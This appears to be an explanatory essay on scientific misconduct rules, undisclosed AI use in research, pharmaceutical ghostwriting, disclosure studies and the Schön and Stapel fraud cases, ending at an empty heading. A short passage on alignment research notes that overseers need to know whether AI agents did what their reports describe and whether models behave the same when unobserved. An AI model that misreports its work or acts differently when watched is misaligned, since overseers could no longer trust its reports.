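# What scientific misconduct investigations teach about detecting undisclosed AI use in research

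## What counts as research misconduct and who investigates it

Research misconduct means making up data, doctoring data, or passing off someone else's work as one's own. Universities, journals, funding agencies and, in some countries, national boards handle it, each with its own rules and powers. Since chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, these bodies have also received complaints that researchers used AI for part of their work without disclosing it. Some of these complaints describe misconduct in the established sense, some describe a breach of journal rules, and some describe nothing wrong. Telling them apart requires knowing the definitions of misconduct, which are narrower than most people expect.

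### What the US rule covers

The main US rule is a federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 93. It covers biomedical and behavioural research that the Public Health Service (PHS) funds or has been asked to fund. The PHS is the group of federal agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote the regulation in 2024. The new text, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct*, applies to allegations that an institution receives on or after January 1, 2026.

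Fabrication there means "making up data or results and recording or reporting them." Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the research record misrepresents the research. A chemist who runs ten experiments and leaves out the three that failed without saying so may have falsified her results, even though she invented no data. Plagiarism means taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without giving appropriate credit.

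The words "another person's" in the definition of plagiarism matter more now that researchers can submit text written by AI. HHS cites these words to explain why reusing one's own text is not plagiarism. The regulation's definition of a person includes companies and governments but not software. So on a plain reading, a researcher who submits a chatbot's paragraph as her own has not plagiarised the chatbot. She may still have plagiarised someone, because models sometimes reproduce passages from human writing. In a reminder to grant holders, NIH (2026) warns that using AI tools to copy substantial portions of text without disclosure could be plagiarism.

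For a finding of misconduct, the act must also depart significantly from the accepted practices of the research community, the person must have committed it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the evidence must show that the allegation is more likely true than not.

The regulation excludes honest error, differences of opinion, self-plagiarism, and disputes over authorship and credit, including those between former collaborators. Some commenters asked HHS to add "questionable research practices", the usual term for self-serving habits such as trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked. HHS declined and kept the definition that the federal government adopted in 2000. The regulation also excludes conduct more than six years old, unless the researcher has continued to use or cite the disputed work or public health is at stake.

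Of the exclusions from research misconduct, honest error is the one that AI makes hardest to apply. HHS proposed a definition of honest error but dropped it after most commenters called it unnecessary, so committees rely on the ordinary meaning and separate guidance. A researcher can publish a figure that a chatbot made up, believing it is real and without intending to deceive anyone. Spector-Bagdady, in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, expects that such tools may increase unintentional fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Rules that depend on a person's state of mind handle these unintentional cases badly, because the research record needs correcting whether or not anyone is to blame.

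### One allegation from start to finish

Suppose a postdoc tells her university that the survey responses in a colleague's NIH-funded paper look invented.

The first stage is the assessment. The university's research integrity officer, who runs the process, uses easily available information to decide whether the alleged conduct would count as misconduct, whether PHS money is involved, and whether the allegation is specific and credible enough to lead to evidence. If all three answers are yes, the university must open an inquiry. It secures the colleague's research records, if possible before or when he learns of the complaint.

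The inquiry is a preliminary look at the evidence, only to decide whether a full investigation is warranted. The university has 90 days to complete it unless circumstances justify longer. Nobody can find the colleague guilty at this stage or rule on what he intended. He gets to read the inquiry report and comment on it.

If the allegation may have substance, the university must open an investigation within 30 days and finish it within 180 days, unless the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), the HHS office that oversees these cases, extends the deadline. The committee needs members with the right scientific expertise and no unresolved conflict of interest. It must interview the colleague, the postdoc and anyone else it can reasonably identify as having relevant information, record and transcribe those interviews, and follow significant leads, including into other papers. HHS estimated that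 each institution would spend an average of 300 hours on the interviews and 160 on the final report. The colleague has 30 days to respond to a draft of the report. For every allegation the committee upholds, the report identifies the person responsible, the type of misconduct and the state of mind, and lists any publications that need correction or retraction.

A senior official, who cannot be the research integrity officer, then makes the university's decision in writing. After any internal appeal, the file goes to ORI, which checks whether the university was thorough, competent and fair. ORI can send the file back for more work, gather its own evidence, close the case, settle it, or make a separate federal finding. The colleague can contest such a finding before an administrative law judge if he files within 30 days.

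The deadlines add up to ten months, so a case that meets all of them can still spend that long inside the university before any appeal and before ORI starts its review.

### What each body can do

The university is in the strongest position at the start because it employs the accused and can get the records. It can also punish conduct that the federal definition leaves out, because HHS lets institutions keep their own standards. A university's finding under those standards stands even if ORI makes no finding.

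ORI mostly reviews institutions' investigations. When it directly receives an allegation that warrants an inquiry, it normally refers the matter to the institution. HHS can respond to ORI's findings with correction or retraction of the research record, supervision of future grants, special review of funding requests, exclusion from advisory roles, termination of an award, or recovery of money already spent. A different HHS official decides whether to bar someone from federal funding altogether. ORI may publish its findings, but the public record of misconduct has large gaps because university investigation reports are not public and HHS dropped a proposal to let ORI publish notices of university cases in which it made no finding itself.

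The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds most non-medical fields. Its inspector general, a watchdog office inside the agency that also reports directly to Congress, can investigate misconduct itself or let the university investigate first. The office reports to NSF's management, which decides on findings and penalties. NSF amended its definition of misconduct for awards from December 8, 2025. According to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*, the definition now covers misconduct committed directly or through other people, entities or tools, including AI-based tools.

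Since 2020, the National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct (Npof), rather than universities, has decided every research misconduct case in Sweden. The statute it applies covers serious deviations from good practice in the form of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, committed intentionally or through gross negligence, according to Lund University's *Misconduct in research*. *Guidance for HEIs efforts to prevent manage and follow up* (2023), from SUHF, the association of Swedish universities, explains that universities still handle lesser breaches. The employer, not the board, chooses the punishment and has six months to report what it did, according to *Country Report Sweden* from ENRIO, the European network of research integrity offices. The employer must also report back when the board finds fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and a serious breach, but neither intent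 nor gross negligence, which gives Sweden a way to deal with false data published unintentionally.

The board's caseload is small. In 2024 it received 32 reports, 19 of them from individuals, and decided 42 cases, finding misconduct in 11, according to Uppsala University's *Fewer research misconduct cases but recurrent patterns remain* (2025). The board later dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, over allegedly AI-invented references in a book, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). Dignum denied that the references were fabricated and spoke of "ordinary editing mistakes".

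Journals have little power beyond controlling what they publish. An editor can ask an author for raw data or reject a manuscript, and can attach a warning to a published paper, correct it or retract it. The editor cannot seize a notebook or compel a co-author to talk, so a journal with serious suspicions usually writes to the author's employer and waits for a response. Many editors follow procedures from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journals and publishers. COPE only advises, and has no power to find a researcher guilty of misconduct or retract a paper.

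### Why a retraction is not a finding

A retraction is a journal's notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. The reason may be fraud, but it may also be a contaminated sample or a bug that the authors found and reported themselves. A researcher can also commit misconduct with no published paper to retract. For example, ORI recently made a finding against a former assistant professor at the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center over research in two grant applications.

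Part 93 separates the two steps. A university may tell a journal that data look unreliable while its case is still open, and after a finding, ORI may tell the journal which papers need attention.

A case at the University of Borås in Sweden shows that retractions, university and publisher investigations, and national misconduct rulings can proceed separately. Five articles linked to one researcher were retracted, and the university investigated internally for breaches of good practice. It referred the matter to the national board only later, when it received a report of suspected outright misconduct, according to the university's *Research misconduct investigation*. Meanwhile, the publisher Taylor & Francis was running its own investigation, in part because the researcher had refused its request to retract certain other articles. At that point there were five retractions and no ruling on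 misconduct. Retraction counts are an unreliable measure of fraud because they include some honest mistakes and miss some frauds.

### Language models, agents and alignment research

A language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. It can write fluent prose, working code and plausible tables of numbers. It can also produce a reference to an article that does not exist, or measurements that nobody took. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) describe agentic AI as able to tackle complex problems "with some degree of planning and autonomy". In a laboratory, an agent can write the code for an experiment, run it, read the output and draft the paper.

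Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, including how to tell whether a model behaves the same way when nothing indicates that it is being observed. AI agents now do some of this research themselves. Their overseers already know that AI was involved, but still need to know whether the agent did what its report describes and whether the result is right.

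Much alignment research takes place inside AI companies, where the bodies described above mostly have no authority. Part 93 covers an industrial laboratory only if the laboratory applies for or receives PHS money. NSF's definition is tied to its own funding and review process. Sweden's *Act on responsibility for good research practice* (Swedish Council for Higher Education, 2019) is aimed at public bodies and degree-awarding institutions. None of these rules covers a company that pays for its own experiments and posts the results on its own website.

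### Four questions

"This paper is AI" can mean several things. An investigator has to determine separately whether the researchers used AI, for which part of the work, whether the rules permitted that use, whether the researchers disclosed it where required, and whether the result is sound.

Two doctors might each use a chatbot for a paper on blood pressure. One measures 400 real patients, analyses the readings properly, and asks the chatbot to tidy her English. The other writes every sentence himself, and writes well, but his 400 patients do not exist and the chatbot generated their readings.

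| | Polished prose, real data | Human prose, invented data |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers use AI? | Yes | Yes |
| For which part? | The wording | The data |
| Permitted and disclosed? | Often permitted; the duty to disclose varies | No; he presents generated numbers as measurements |
| Is the result sound? | As sound as her data and analysis | No; there was no study |

Software that looks for machine-written text would be more likely to flag the first paper than the second, though only the second is fraudulent. NIH staff make the same distinction. They list editing or polishing text among the things researchers may do where policies allow, and list generating data with AI while claiming another origin as possible fabrication or falsification. ORI issued guidance on the subject in August 2026. As University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research* summarises it, undisclosed use of AI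 to generate or process data may be evidence of fabrication or falsification, and disclosure helps a researcher's defence without guaranteeing it. The second paper would still be fraudulent if the doctor had admitted in a footnote that a chatbot supplied some "data support", because he had no patients.

A mathematician who hides that a model found her proof may have broken a journal's rule, but the proof is still correct. An AI agent can also report a wrong number because of a bug, even if everyone approved and declared its use.

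Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) treated several of these questions separately: how the provost had used AI in his writing, whether he had met the requirements of the publications that printed it, whether he had been honest about it, and whether he had breached college policy. Despite limits in the evidence, the review committee found that he had used AI to alter his writing meaningfully, in violation of at least one publication's requirements, and had not been forthcoming about it. The committee was not acting under the college's complaint procedures and recommended no discipline. Its findings do not address whether the scholarship was sound, which was outside its charge.

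The publisher Frontiers, in *AI in research* (2026), argues against treating every AI-related issue as misconduct, and the federal definition supports this view. But the two are not entirely separate. NIH will not consider grant applications that AI has substantially developed, and a 2025 notice quoted in University of Maine's *NIH Notice* warns that the agency may refer the matter to ORI if AI use is discovered after an award. Funders' policies also help define the "accepted practices" against which a misconduct committee judges a researcher's conduct, so breaking an AI policy can help establish one of the conditions for a finding. The committee must still show fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

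## Undisclosed help, from ghostwriters to AI

Since at least the 1990s, drug companies have paid firms to draft medical articles and then recruited academics to sign them, a practice known as ghostwriting. It is the closest precedent for undisclosed AI use, because in both cases readers do not know that part of the work is not the named author's. The main difference is that a company's ghostwriter had a product to promote, whereas a chatbot mostly supplies what the author asks for, whether or not it is correct.

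### Company drafts under academics' names

The fullest account concerns hormone therapy for menopause. More than 14,000 people sued the drug company Wyeth over breast cancers they blamed on its pill Prempro. About 1,500 internal documents became public after the journal *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* intervened in the case to have them unsealed. Fugh-Berman (2010) used them in *The Haunting of Medical Journals* to reconstruct how Wyeth produced its articles. She had been a paid expert witness for the plaintiffs, so her judgements call for some caution, but much of her account consists of the companies' own emails and price lists.

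Wyeth worked mostly with a communications firm called DesignWrite. A DesignWrite writer produced a first draft, sent it to Wyeth, and revised it to fit Wyeth's comments. The academic "author" received the draft only after this revision, and the writer added any comments from the academic to a third version. DesignWrite helped submit the paper to a journal, and its writers answered the peer reviewers' criticisms. The firm charged $25,000 for each of four clinical trial reports and, at first, $20,000 for a review article. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the academics received money for signing.

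The arrangement affected what doctors read. A large trial showed in 2002 that hormone therapy raised the risk of breast cancer and did not prevent heart disease. Many of the ghostwritten articles disputed the link with breast cancer or wrongly implied that these cancers were less aggressive. In 2003 a DesignWrite employee said the marketing team wanted to keep some metabolic results out of the main paper on another Wyeth product because they would make the paper unusable for promotion.

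Some of the academics did real work. After a DesignWrite manager told one of them that "we become your postdocs", she asked whether she would be more of an editor than a writer. She then found many factual errors in the outline and refused to be an author until DesignWrite had made her changes. Another tried to credit the ghostwriter as a co-author but failed.

Contributions varied so much that people can disagree about who wrote an article even when they have the correspondence. In 2009 a US appeals court called a writing company the "true author" of a paper on breast cancer and progestins, one of the hormones in Prempro. The journal's publisher later investigated and told the listed author that it did not consider the paper ghostwritten.

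Readers of the journals could not join this argument. One set of articles on hormone therapy and breast health went to 128,000 physicians. Its printed acknowledgement mentioned an educational grant from Wyeth but not DesignWrite, which had received $25,000 per article.

Lawsuits over Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, exposed a similar system. Merck employees prepared reports of clinical trials, sometimes with outside publishing firms, and then recruited academics as authors, often listing them first or second. For review articles, Merck's marketing staff planned the manuscripts and hired firms to write them, and an academic was commonly listed as the sole author. Of 24 published trial reports, 22 disclosed Merck's financial support, but only 36 of 72 reviews disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or whether the author had received money from the company. Disclosing the funding of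 a trial report did not necessarily reveal who had written it.

### How common it was, and how it came out

Estimates of how common ghostwriting was depend heavily on how researchers looked for it. The simplest method is to ask authors. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Ghost guardians* (2011) describes a survey of authors who had published in six leading medical journals in 2008. Based on their answers, 7.9% of articles had a ghost author, down from 11.5% in an earlier survey of articles from 1996.

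In *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007) instead compared trial protocols, the plans submitted for approval before a trial, with the published papers. They examined 44 company-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 33 of them (75%), someone who had written the protocol, analysed the data or written the manuscript was neither listed as an author nor acknowledged. Five protocols named their writers, all company employees. None of the five was mentioned in the published paper, although one protocol had stated that its writer would be listed as an author.

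Part of the gap between 8% and 75% comes from what the researchers counted. The Danish sample contained only company trials, and in 31 of them the uncredited people were statisticians, whom many authors might not think of as ghosts. The method also matters, because authors who hide help from readers have a reason to hide it from a survey, but they can't change a protocol that an ethics committee already has on file.

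More recent evidence also suggests that acknowledgements are a poor guide. Bernisson (2026), in *A portrait of commissioned literature*, built a database of 29,911 medical papers involving commissioned writing. Most came from a search for acknowledgements that mention medical writing, which can only find papers that are open about it. Bernisson found 4,784 papers another way, through publication lists from the firms' websites and from an archive of internal industry documents. Only 868 of these (18%) thanked a firm in the acknowledgements. About a third had an author from one of the firms, mostly from a single research institute. At least 48% therefore neither thanked a firm nor had an author from one. Some of these firms also carry out research, so some of the 4,784 papers may not involve hidden writing.

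Even when ghostwriting becomes public, the journal may not act for years. In 2000 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review concluding that the weedkiller Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit revealed an email in which an employee of Monsanto, Roundup's maker, proposed that the company write a new paper and that outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", as they had for the 2000 review. The journal retracted the review only in late 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Two scholars, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, had written to the editors four months earlier. One of the editors said theirs was the first complaint to reach him. By then other papers had cited the review 614 times.

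The people involved still dispute what the emails prove. The only surviving author's college said in 2017 that it had found "no evidence" that he broke its rule against signing ghostwritten papers. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, points out that the acknowledgements thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions". The retraction notice also criticised the review's science, because it relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies of cancer when other studies existed, but this does not show that the conclusion was false. In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that the journal should reverse its decision. Retraction Watch reported in *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) that by June 2026 a publisher was investigating two more papers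 on glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient. Their authors deny that anyone ghostwrote them.

The proof in these cases came from emails, price lists, drafts and protocols, and it surfaced mostly because someone sued. Nobody uncovered a case by reading the articles closely, because the ghostwriters were professionals and peer reviewers saw a competent manuscript with an academic's name on it. Firms knew such records were dangerous. Gøtzsche and colleagues cite a report that some firms erased the file history of documents before submission. For a paper written with a chatbot, the equivalent evidence is the chat history and earlier drafts, which a journal rarely sees.

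### What journals ask authors to declare

Journals therefore depend on authors to disclose AI use. In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, and COPE, the advisory body for editors, both said that an AI system cannot be an author and that authors must declare using one. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley also updated their instructions (He and Bu, 2025, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*).

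The declaration usually goes in the paper itself. The medical editors' committee asks authors to describe help with writing in the acknowledgements, and help with data, analysis or figures in the methods section. It also asks for this information in the cover letter. He and Bu found that a few journals ask for it only in the cover letter or the submission system, where readers won't see it.

Very few leading journals forbid authors from using AI. He and Bu classified the policies of 5,114 of them in January 2025 and found that 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no identifiable policy on authors' use of AI, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without mandatory disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

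Disclosure rules differ most on light editing. Springer Nature exempts "AI-assisted copy editing", which means improving the grammar, style and readability of text that a person wrote. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) requires authors to disclose all AI-generated content and tells those who are unsure to disclose. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) compared the rules of four computing societies. Two of them, including the ACM, give authors some criteria for deciding what to disclose, such as whether the AI produced new text or only helped with the writing. The other two ask for disclosure of any use, so an author who asks a chatbot to fix her commas may have to disclose it at one venue but not at another. None of the four explains what details a disclosure statement should contain.

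### Whether authors comply

In the largest test of whether these rules work, He and Bu estimated the spread of AI-written text in 5.2 million papers from changes in word frequencies. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, AI text grew at about the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy. Nearly all the policies permit AI as long as authors declare it, so there was little reason to expect them to slow its use. He and Bu suggest that slowing it may not be the policies' purpose, although the title of their paper presents the result as a failure. A better test is whether authors declare their use of AI.

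Researchers mostly do not disclose AI help with writing. Among 75,172 full texts published since 2023, He and Bu found only 76, or about 0.1%, that disclosed it in the methods or acknowledgements. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. Even then, by their estimate, only one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical signs of it. About two thirds of the disclosing papers came from journals with an AI policy. About 70% of the journals had one, so this is close to the share expected if policies made no difference to disclosure, although the sample is small and some journals publish far more than others.

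He and Bu acknowledge weaknesses in these figures. Their method works on groups of papers and cannot identify individual ones. It cannot distinguish AI-polished text from AI-generated text, so some of the undisclosed use may have needed no disclosure. They did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and a recent policy would not yet have affected published papers. The full texts came disproportionately from open-access publishers. A search of methods and acknowledgements may also miss declarations in a separate section before the references, where many journals ask for them. The true disclosure rate is probably above 0.1%, but it would have to be many times higher to close the gap.

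Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, used a commercial detector to check 7,251 articles published between January 2022 and March 2025 in *JAMA Network Open*, which requires disclosure. The detector flagged an article if at least a tenth of the text was probably AI-generated. By March 2025 it was flagging 11.2% of articles. It flagged invited commentaries about three times as often as original research.

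Of the 195 articles flagged over the whole period, only six (3.1%) disclosed AI help with the writing. That figure probably understates how often authors who used AI disclosed it. Before chatbots became popular, the detector was already flagging up to 2.2% of articles in some months, and most of those must have been false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one article in a hundred throughout the period, false alarms would account for about 70 of the 195.

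The detector also missed most of the articles that disclosed AI use, flagging only six of fifteen (40%). Fifteen articles are too few for a reliable rate, and some of their authors may have used AI too lightly to reach the threshold. Still, a low score is weak evidence that nobody used AI.

Economists' working papers, drafts circulated before journal publication, show an even weaker link between disclosure and detection. For *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie (2026) collected 56,585 working papers from 24 series, up to October 2026. Among those written after 2022, about one in eight of the papers that a detector flagged disclosed AI use, and about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use were flagged. The overlap was only modestly larger than expected by chance.

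One reason is that about four in five of the disclosures covered code, data, searches or analysis, which leave no trace in the prose. Most of the rest concerned writing alone. An economist who had AI write all her estimation code but wrote the paper herself would disclose AI use without being flagged by the detector. A colleague who had AI polish his introduction might be flagged even if his venue didn't require him to disclose that. A flagged paper without a disclosure statement is therefore not necessarily a breach of the rules. By the second half of 2026, about one in five of the working papers disclosed AI use, far above the rate He and Bu found in journals in early 2025. Fourie treats these disclosures as largely voluntary.

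### More statements, little information

Disclosure is even more common at computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi looked for disclosure statements in 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, two leading AI conferences. They found them in 64% of the ICLR papers and 40% of the EMNLP papers.

Both conferences asked authors for the information. ICLR encouraged them to include a separate section in the paper, and EMNLP let them answer either in the text or in a checklist at submission. A rule on a journal's website affects only authors who read and remember it, whereas an author filling in a form has to answer the question, leave it blank or lie. This probably explains some of the difference from journals, although computer scientists are also more comfortable with AI and these papers are more recent. EMNLP had the lower rate, so there is no sign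 that a checklist works better than a section in the paper, but the comparison is rough because one group includes all submissions and the other only accepted papers.

Most of the AI-use statements mention editing the paper (96.5% at ICLR and 81.4% at EMNLP), but only about 2% at either conference mention generating synthetic data. Yet the 109 computer scientists surveyed by Mohapatra and Pruthi ranked synthetic data as the use that most needed disclosure and put editing near the bottom. This does not prove that authors are hiding other uses, since editing is also far more common. But readers learn almost nothing from these statements about the parts of the work that could make the result wrong.

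One statement appeared word for word in 95 different ICLR submissions, and shared authors did not explain the repetition. According to the statement, a language model had polished the writing but played no part in the ideas, methods or analysis, and the authors took full responsibility. It covers all the details that the surveyed researchers expected, and a detector classified it as AI-generated. The statement may be true of all 95 papers, but an author who had used AI for the whole study could have pasted in the same words.

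A conference checklist encourages formulaic disclosures. It usually asks whether the authors used AI, and "yes" covers both a spelling check and an invented dataset. Organisers can easily see whether a statement is there, but they have no practical way to check whether it is true. The safest course for an author is to admit to something harmless in wording others have already used, which gives the conference a high disclosure rate but doesn't tell it what its authors did.

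Disclosure statements become useful when they are specific enough to be proved wrong. Fourie's own paper names three AI models and describes what each did. One drafted the text, another edited it and coordinated the revision, and a third helped prepare code and check documents. If a number in the paper is wrong, a reader knows where to start looking for the cause. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a similar template, in which authors list the important tasks they did and did not give to AI and explain how they checked the output.

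### Whether honesty costs authors trust

Authors may have good reasons to be vague about their use of AI. He and Bu suggest fear of tougher reviews or damaged reputations, and cite work outside publishing that supports the worry. Schilke and Reimann concluded that disclosing AI use erodes trust, and Reif, Larrick and Soll found that people think less of those who use it.

An experiment with research abstracts had more mixed results. As Mohapatra and Pruthi summarise it, Akpinar and colleagues (2026) showed readers abstracts with statements describing different amounts of human and AI involvement. Readers rated human-written abstracts edited by AI highest for clarity, and abstracts written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust. Without a statement, readers speculated about the text's origin, and adding a statement increased their trust.

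These results can all be right if the effect of a disclosure depends on what readers would have assumed without it. If they would have assumed that a person wrote everything, disclosing AI use can only hurt. If they already suspect AI, learning that it only edited the text is reassuring. Readers have more reason to be suspicious now than in 2023, so the penalty for disclosing light editing has probably shrunk, though the penalty for disclosing that AI wrote the whole text may not have. It is unclear how much of this applies to peer reviewers, who decide whether to accept a paper rather than rate an abstract.

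Fourie's data show no indirect sign that embarrassment keeps authors from disclosing AI use, though it may still matter. If embarrassment kept them quiet, larger teams should disclose more often, because no single member takes the blame. But single authors disclosed more often in the raw figures, and the difference disappeared when Fourie compared papers by the same economist. Some authors may think they have nothing to declare. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which likely reasons for not disclosing included authors' belief that their use was appropriate and a sense that using AI had become normal.

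Even a small penalty for disclosed help gives authors a reason to conceal it, since they then face the penalty only if caught. With detection as weak as it was at *JAMA Network Open*, few will be caught.

### Should authors have to declare language editing?

Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend making the disclosure of language editing optional, and there is a good case for it. On a scale where 5 means disclosure is always necessary, their respondents rated editing below 2.5, compared with 4.02 for generating synthetic data and 3.54 for proposing hypotheses. Requiring disclosure fills papers with statements that hardly anyone needs. It also disadvantages people writing in a second language most, because disclosing language help can reveal that they are not native speakers, which some reviewers may hold against them. Journals also cannot enforce the requirement when the available methods do not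 reliably distinguish polishing from drafting.

The history of ghostwriting is a reason to be careful with the exemption for editing. Fugh-Berman notes that people in the field called ghostwriting "editorial assistance". An author who gives a chatbot eight bullet points and gets back a finished discussion section may sincerely call that editing too. If journals exempt editing without defining it, they will exempt a good deal of ghostwriting by AI.

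A workable definition could exempt AI use from disclosure when the author had already written a complete version of the passage and the AI's changes left its claims, numbers and references alone. The survey supports this kind of line. Respondents rated disclosure about half a point more necessary when the AI did most of the work, and slightly under half a point less necessary when the author did. The exemption would not cover translation, because respondents rated the need to disclose it at 3.31 and Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that it can introduce subtle errors.

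With that limit, journals would lose little by dropping the requirement to disclose language editing. They could then insist on specific answers about drafting, code, data and analysis, where hidden AI use is more likely to affect the result. Some authors will still want to mention editing, since a statement made at submission can help if a detector later wrongly flags the paper. A saved copy of the text from before the edit would help more, because an editor could compare the two versions to see what the AI changed.

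## How fabricated research has come to light

Invented data usually become public because someone close to the work speaks up, whereas ghostwriting mostly came to light through lawsuits. In *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science*, Stroebe, Postmes and Spears (2012) reviewed known fraud cases and concluded that whistleblowers with inside information had exposed most of them. They used a convenience sample, meaning the cases they could find, so the result fits famous frauds better than fraud in general. Nobody can say exactly what share of frauds is exposed in each way, because most university reports are confidential and every count leaves out undiscovered frauds.

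Suspicion can also start when another laboratory fails to reproduce a result, or when a researcher's output looks implausibly large or good. A reader with no connection to the authors may notice something the reviewers missed. Someone who compares hundreds of papers may find the same names, phrases or images recurring in them. Such comparisons probably account for more retracted papers today than any other route, even if insiders start more of the cases about individual researchers. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, found that journals now publish most retraction notices in batches of more than ten.

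### Schön: the same noise in different experiments

Jan Hendrik Schön was a physicist at Bell Labs, then the research arm of the telecommunications company Lucent. Around 2000 he reported spectacular results in electronics, including a transistor made from a single molecule. At his most productive, he published a paper about every eight days.

That pace did not lead to an investigation. Managers heard of problems with his work in autumn 2001 but blamed sloppiness and poor record-keeping, according to Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct*. They acted the following spring, after learning that figures from different experiments looked alike.

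The curves matched even in their noise, the small random fluctuations in any measurement. Two real measurements never fluctuate identically, even on the same device. If graphs for two different devices share their noise, at least one of them does not show what its caption describes. A reader can spot this in the published paper without access to the laboratory.

Bell Labs appointed a committee of five scientists in late May 2002. Their *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) covers 24 allegations of three types: data that reappeared under a different label, data too precise for a real experiment, and results that contradicted known physics.

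The committee asked for the raw data and learned that Schön had deleted virtually all of it, reportedly because his old computer lacked memory. He had kept no systematic laboratory records. He had damaged or thrown away some of his devices, and others were damaged in transit, so none still worked. Others had supplied starting materials, but he had done nearly all the remaining work alone, and no co-author had witnessed any of the most important results.

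The committee relied instead on electronic drafts of the papers, which still contained the processed numbers behind the graphs, so it could compare curves exactly rather than by eye. It found whole datasets relabelled as data from other materials, pieces of curves reused in several figures, and mathematical functions plotted as if they were measurements. Identical curves appeared several times in a figure on superconductivity in a plastic called polythiophene. Schön conceded that those data were invalid but could not explain where they had come from. Elsewhere he said that he had made honest mistakes, or had wanted to show something he had really observed more convincingly.

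The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations. Two others had no clear link to a publication. The remaining six were troubling but not proved, largely for lack of records, even though this was one of the clearest known frauds.

Physicists elsewhere had struggled to reproduce the results, but that did not settle the matter, because a laboratory can fail to replicate a real result if it lacks the right sample or skill. The committee could not directly confirm or refute the physics either, because key equipment no longer produced the exceptional results on which many of the experiments depended. But it could show that the published figures were not what Schön had said they were, which is enough for a finding of misconduct.

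The committee cleared all the co-authors of misconduct. It was less sure whether they had done enough to check the work, because physicists had no agreed standard for what a co-author must verify.

### Stapel: warnings that nobody followed up

Diederik Stapel was a prominent social psychologist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. In 2011 three junior researchers reported suspected misconduct in his work, and the university suspended him that September. *Dutch 'Lord of the Data' Forged Dozens of Studies* (2011), a news report in *Science*, describes how he worked.

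Stapel would plan an experiment with a student or colleague, down to the questionnaire, then say he would run it at schools or universities where he had special arrangements. No experiment took place. He made up a dataset and gave it to the collaborator to analyse, or claimed to have found an old one that he had never had time to analyse. Many of his students graduated without ever running an experiment, because he told them that analysis and writing were a better use of their time. If they asked for the raw data, he made excuses and sometimes threatened and insulted them.

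The data were not fabricated very skilfully. Many datasets had improbably large effects and other statistical oddities. But colleagues who failed to replicate his results tended to blame themselves, and they meant it as a compliment when they called his data too good to be true. At least two groups had raised questions about his work earlier, but nobody had followed up on them.

Committees from three universities examined all 137 of Diederik Stapel's publications. In a 2013 letter to *The Psychologist*, the committees' chairs, Levelt and colleagues, reported 55 fraudulent papers, another 10 with serious evidence of fraud, and 10 dissertations by his students that rested at least partly on fraudulent data. Univers' *Levelt* (2012), an article in Tilburg's university newspaper, dates the first confirmed fraud to 2004 and the earliest suspicious work to 1996. He published invented data for at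 least seven years, during which his peers, editors and reviewers noticed "virtually nothing of all the impossibilities, peculiarities and sloppiness", according to the final report, as quoted by BioEdge.

In its interim findings, the University of Groningen (2011) committee attributed the late discovery to Stapel's calculating, manipulative style and his abuse of his position. The final report put much of the blame on the field, where science had "failed" on a major scale, according to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012). The committees criticised the habit of arranging research to confirm the hypothesis, which they called verification bias. A colleague whose experiments always succeed does not stand out in a field where researchers routinely leave out experiments that fail.

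The earlier warnings support the second explanation. A manipulative man can deceive his students, but other people did doubt him and had no effective way to raise their concerns. Counting on junior researchers to come forward also means relying on the people with the most to lose, because the professor they would report controls their data, their references and their degree.

### MIT: a question about the laboratory

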